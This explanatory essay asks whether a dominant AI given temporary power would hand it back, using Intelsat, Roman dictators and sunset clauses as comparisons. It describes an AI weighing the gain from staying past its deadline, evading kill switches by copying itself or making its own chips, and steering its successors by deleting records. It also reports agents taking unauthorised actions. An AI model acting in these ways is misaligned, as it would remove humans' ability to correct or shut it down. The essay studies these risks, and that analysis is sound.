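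Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" see the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He was wary of this because an American of 1800, shown the country in 2000, might have rejected it, including interracial marriage. He also expected direct voting to take over gradually, as people's decisions came closer to what they would want on reflection. But the AI itself would estimate how close they had come, so it would in effect decide when its guidance was no longer needed.

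Yudkowsky writes in a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, that the proposal should be carried out with an extremely advanced AI only if its makers are extremely confident they can give it complicated goals.

Toby Ord and William MacAskill would leave more of the thinking to people. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "long reflection" in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would take its time working out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Someone would have to prevent wars and a rush to claim other star systems in the meantime, and a dominant AI could do so while leaving people free to argue. Robin Hanson has objected that enforcing such a pause would take a world government that might never let it end. It is also unclear when the reflection would be over. If ending it required general agreement, a small minority could prolong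 it indefinitely, and if the AI could declare it over, the AI would also choose which conclusion counted.

### What happened to Intelsat

A third plan is to give several governments joint control of the first AGI for a limited time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. The project might later give up that power, but doing so "would be the project's choice". The paper recommends an explicitly temporary arrangement, because people should be able to design a better one later with AI's help.

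Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for nine founding countries, led by the United States. The countries would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

The model for such a design is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) explains that the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and got one in 1964 by offering its allies a deal. Under the interim agreements, it held 60.1 per cent of the votes, with a guarantee of at least 50.5 per cent however many countries joined, and an American company, Comsat, managed the satellites. In return, it promised to negotiate new terms later. Everyone expected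 the American lead in technology to shrink by then, and American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

The United States kept its promise. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which opened for signature seven years after the interim one, capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent and ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

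The handover was late, though. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) set members a target of 1 January 1970, but the new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*. The interim agreement was to remain in force until it was replaced, so the country that gained most from the old terms lost nothing by the delay.

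Forethought's draft has a similar weakness, because it sets a deadline but no penalty or default if the members miss it. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52 per cent of the shares that determine votes, so no amendment could pass without it. Replacing the treaty would presumably need at least as much support. If the United States liked the interim terms, it could keep them by rejecting every alternative.

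The United States might also have more reason to do so than it had in 1971. It expected to lose its lead in satellites, but a lead in AGI might keep growing. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that this could make the country less willing to give up later influence in exchange for control at the start.

### Why a deadline might not hold

Suppose that a temporary ruler would gain *G* by staying past its date, but that others have a chance *p* of removing it and making it suffer a loss *L*. If it cares only about these results, it will stay when

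(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If a ruler would lose four times as much by being removed as it would gain by staying past its term, it stays whenever the chance of removal is below 20 per cent. A weak ruler facing a 50 per cent chance would leave on time, but a dominant AI facing a 1 per cent chance would stay. Every rival the AI disarmed while keeping order would have reduced that chance further. As the chance approaches zero, a ruler is sure to leave only if it has nothing to gain by staying.

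The gain need not be selfish. Suppose the Administrator, the AI that enforces a weapons treaty, is in the last month of its fifty-year term. If no state has broken the treaty, the danger may have passed, or the Administrator may be holding it back, and the record would look the same either way. If violations have increased, the case for staying is even more obvious. The Administrator would also know more about the danger than anyone else, so the states would have to rely largely on its reports to decide whether they could manage without it.

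### What could make it leave

One safeguard is to leave some rivals strong enough to enforce the date. This would raise *p*, but an AI system that its rivals could defeat would not be dominant, and it might fail to stop the wars or weapons that justified its power. Goertzel would reject the idea for another reason, since he thinks an AI would seek power because it had rivals.

Another safeguard is to have others control something the AI needs. Forethought's draft project would put half of its data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. It would also encrypt the AI models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could run them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip supplies across democratic countries.

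Such controls work best if power ends when nobody acts. After 1689 the English Parliament authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, so the king had to summon it regularly to keep a lawful army. The founders of an AGI project could likewise agree to unlock their models for one year at a time. A deadlock would then end the project's power, whereas at Intelsat it prolonged the old terms.

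Forethought intends the kill switches mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project. They would be less useful against an AI system that had secretly copied itself or learned to make its own chips. Parliament's control of the army also depended on soldiers who needed pay and officers who cared whether their orders were legal.

The remaining factor is the AI's own goals. Its makers could try to give it the goal of stopping on the agreed date, so that *G* was zero or less, but almost any unfinished task gives a system some reason to keep running. Current systems do not reliably respect even narrow limits. In 2026 leading developers disclosed several cases in which their agents did things they were not authorised to do, some during tests.

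### Six months in Rome

The Roman Republic had an office much like a temporary dominant power. When the Senate wanted a single commander in an emergency, a consul named a dictator, who could overrule the other magistrates for up to six months. By tradition, the first dictator took office in about 500 BCE. Cincinnatus, the most famous, is supposed to have beaten the enemy and resigned on the sixteenth day. The stories about the earliest dictators are unreliable, but Romans used the office dozens of times over three centuries, and no surviving account describes anyone in that time turning it into permanent rule.

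Dictators had good reason to leave. Their soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign, and the consuls and Senate stayed in place throughout. A dictator who resigned could also look forward to more honours and offices among the same people.

By the first century BCE, Roman soldiers served for years at a time and expected their generals to provide land when they retired. Sulla marched on Rome with such an army, and in 82 BCE an assembly made him dictator with no time limit. He gave up the office voluntarily within about three years. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BCE, then for longer terms, and in early 44 BCE he became dictator for life. Senators killed him within weeks, and a new law abolished the dictatorship.

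Abolishing the dictatorship did not prevent one-man rule. Augustus refused to be dictator, but in 27 BCE he accepted a ten-year command of the provinces where most of the army was stationed. The Senate kept renewing the command, and he still held it when he died in 14 CE. The dictatorship's six-month limit had worked while other people had the means to enforce it, but a term limit did little to constrain a man who controlled the armies.

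### Emergency powers that stayed

Modern governments often put an expiry date, or "sunset clause", in emergency laws. Some of these clauses work. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended after two years, as planned. Other temporary powers become permanent. Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act of 1922 was meant to last one year, but its parliament kept renewing it and made it permanent in 1933. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States Congress gave some of its new surveillance powers an expiry date, then made most of those permanent in 2006. A few of the others lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

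A sunset clause is weakest when the ruler controls the people who vote on renewal. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Nazis were the only legal party, and their parliament renewed it.

Emergency powers can also fail to serve their purpose. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022) compared constitutions around the world and found that natural disasters of the same severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The result is a correlation, and countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways that affect death tolls.

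The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known argument that temporary powers have lasting effects. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he described a "ratchet" in which the American government grew during each war or depression, then shrank afterwards but stayed larger than it would otherwise have been. Officials and the businesses they paid wanted to keep the new programmes, and the public got used to them. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still deduct it today.

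Spending figures give the ratchet less support. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of the American economy in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent in 1948, before the Cold War raised it again. The economist Randall Holcombe questioned in 1993 whether federal spending showed ratchets at all. Governments also grew in countries that avoided the crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest public sectors.

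Higgs could reply that the range of a government's powers matters more than its spending, and tax deduction is a good example. But that makes his claim harder to test, because nobody can easily measure how much authority a government would have had without a war. The cases support a narrower conclusion, that people tend to keep emergency tools that are also useful in normal times. An AI nanny's surveillance network would be such a tool.

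### What a punctual ruler leaves behind

Even a ruler that leaves on time can shape what follows. Sulla used his dictatorship to double the size of the Senate and strip the tribunes, who represented ordinary citizens, of most of their powers. The tribunes had regained their powers by 70 BCE, but the larger Senate and his system of criminal courts lasted much longer. He had also shown later generals that an army could take Rome.

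Intelsat's interim agreement openly set terms for its successor. It required the permanent arrangements to follow the same principles and protect members' investments. The interim committee wrote the report on what those arrangements should be, although the agreement required the report to represent all shades of opinion. These terms helped the handover, since members would probably not have invested in satellites that a new body might take from them. They also prevented countries that joined later from designing the permanent arrangements from scratch.

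An AI system could have much more influence than this. Goertzel's nanny would hand power to a more intelligent AI, and people might be unable to judge the candidates without the nanny's advice. The Administrator would hold the only full record of which states had tried to cheat. By releasing some files and deleting others, it could affect which governments trusted one another for decades, even if it gave up power on schedule.

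### Letting people vote

An institution's makers could leave certain decisions to people instead of ending its power. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could be stable against everything except some people's decisions. It might, for example, preserve democratic decision-making. Machines would make sure that elections took place and that losers left office, while voters remained free to change everything else. Such a system would stop Sulla's march on Rome but allow a vote to restore the tribunes' powers. The researchers think some stability of this sort may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

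The makers would still have to decide who could vote. Forethought warns that countries might be able to create digital citizens very quickly. Suppose a country has 10 per cent of the world's voters and doubles their number every year, while the number of voters elsewhere stays the same. After four years, it would have 64 per cent of the votes. Forethought therefore prefers to fix each country's share in advance, but admits that the shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

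Voters might also depend on the same machines for their news and schooling, so an institution that counted every vote honestly could still influence the result long before polling day without anyone breaking a rule.

The last choice is whether voters could abolish the enforcer. If a simple majority could do so at any time, one angry election might destroy the protection the system was built to give. If no majority could, the enforcer's control would be permanent, however little it interfered. The makers could require two votes twenty years apart. If each vote had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing by mistake, both would pass by mistake 1 per cent of the time. Even after the second vote, people would be relying on a dominant AI to accept the result and switch itself off.
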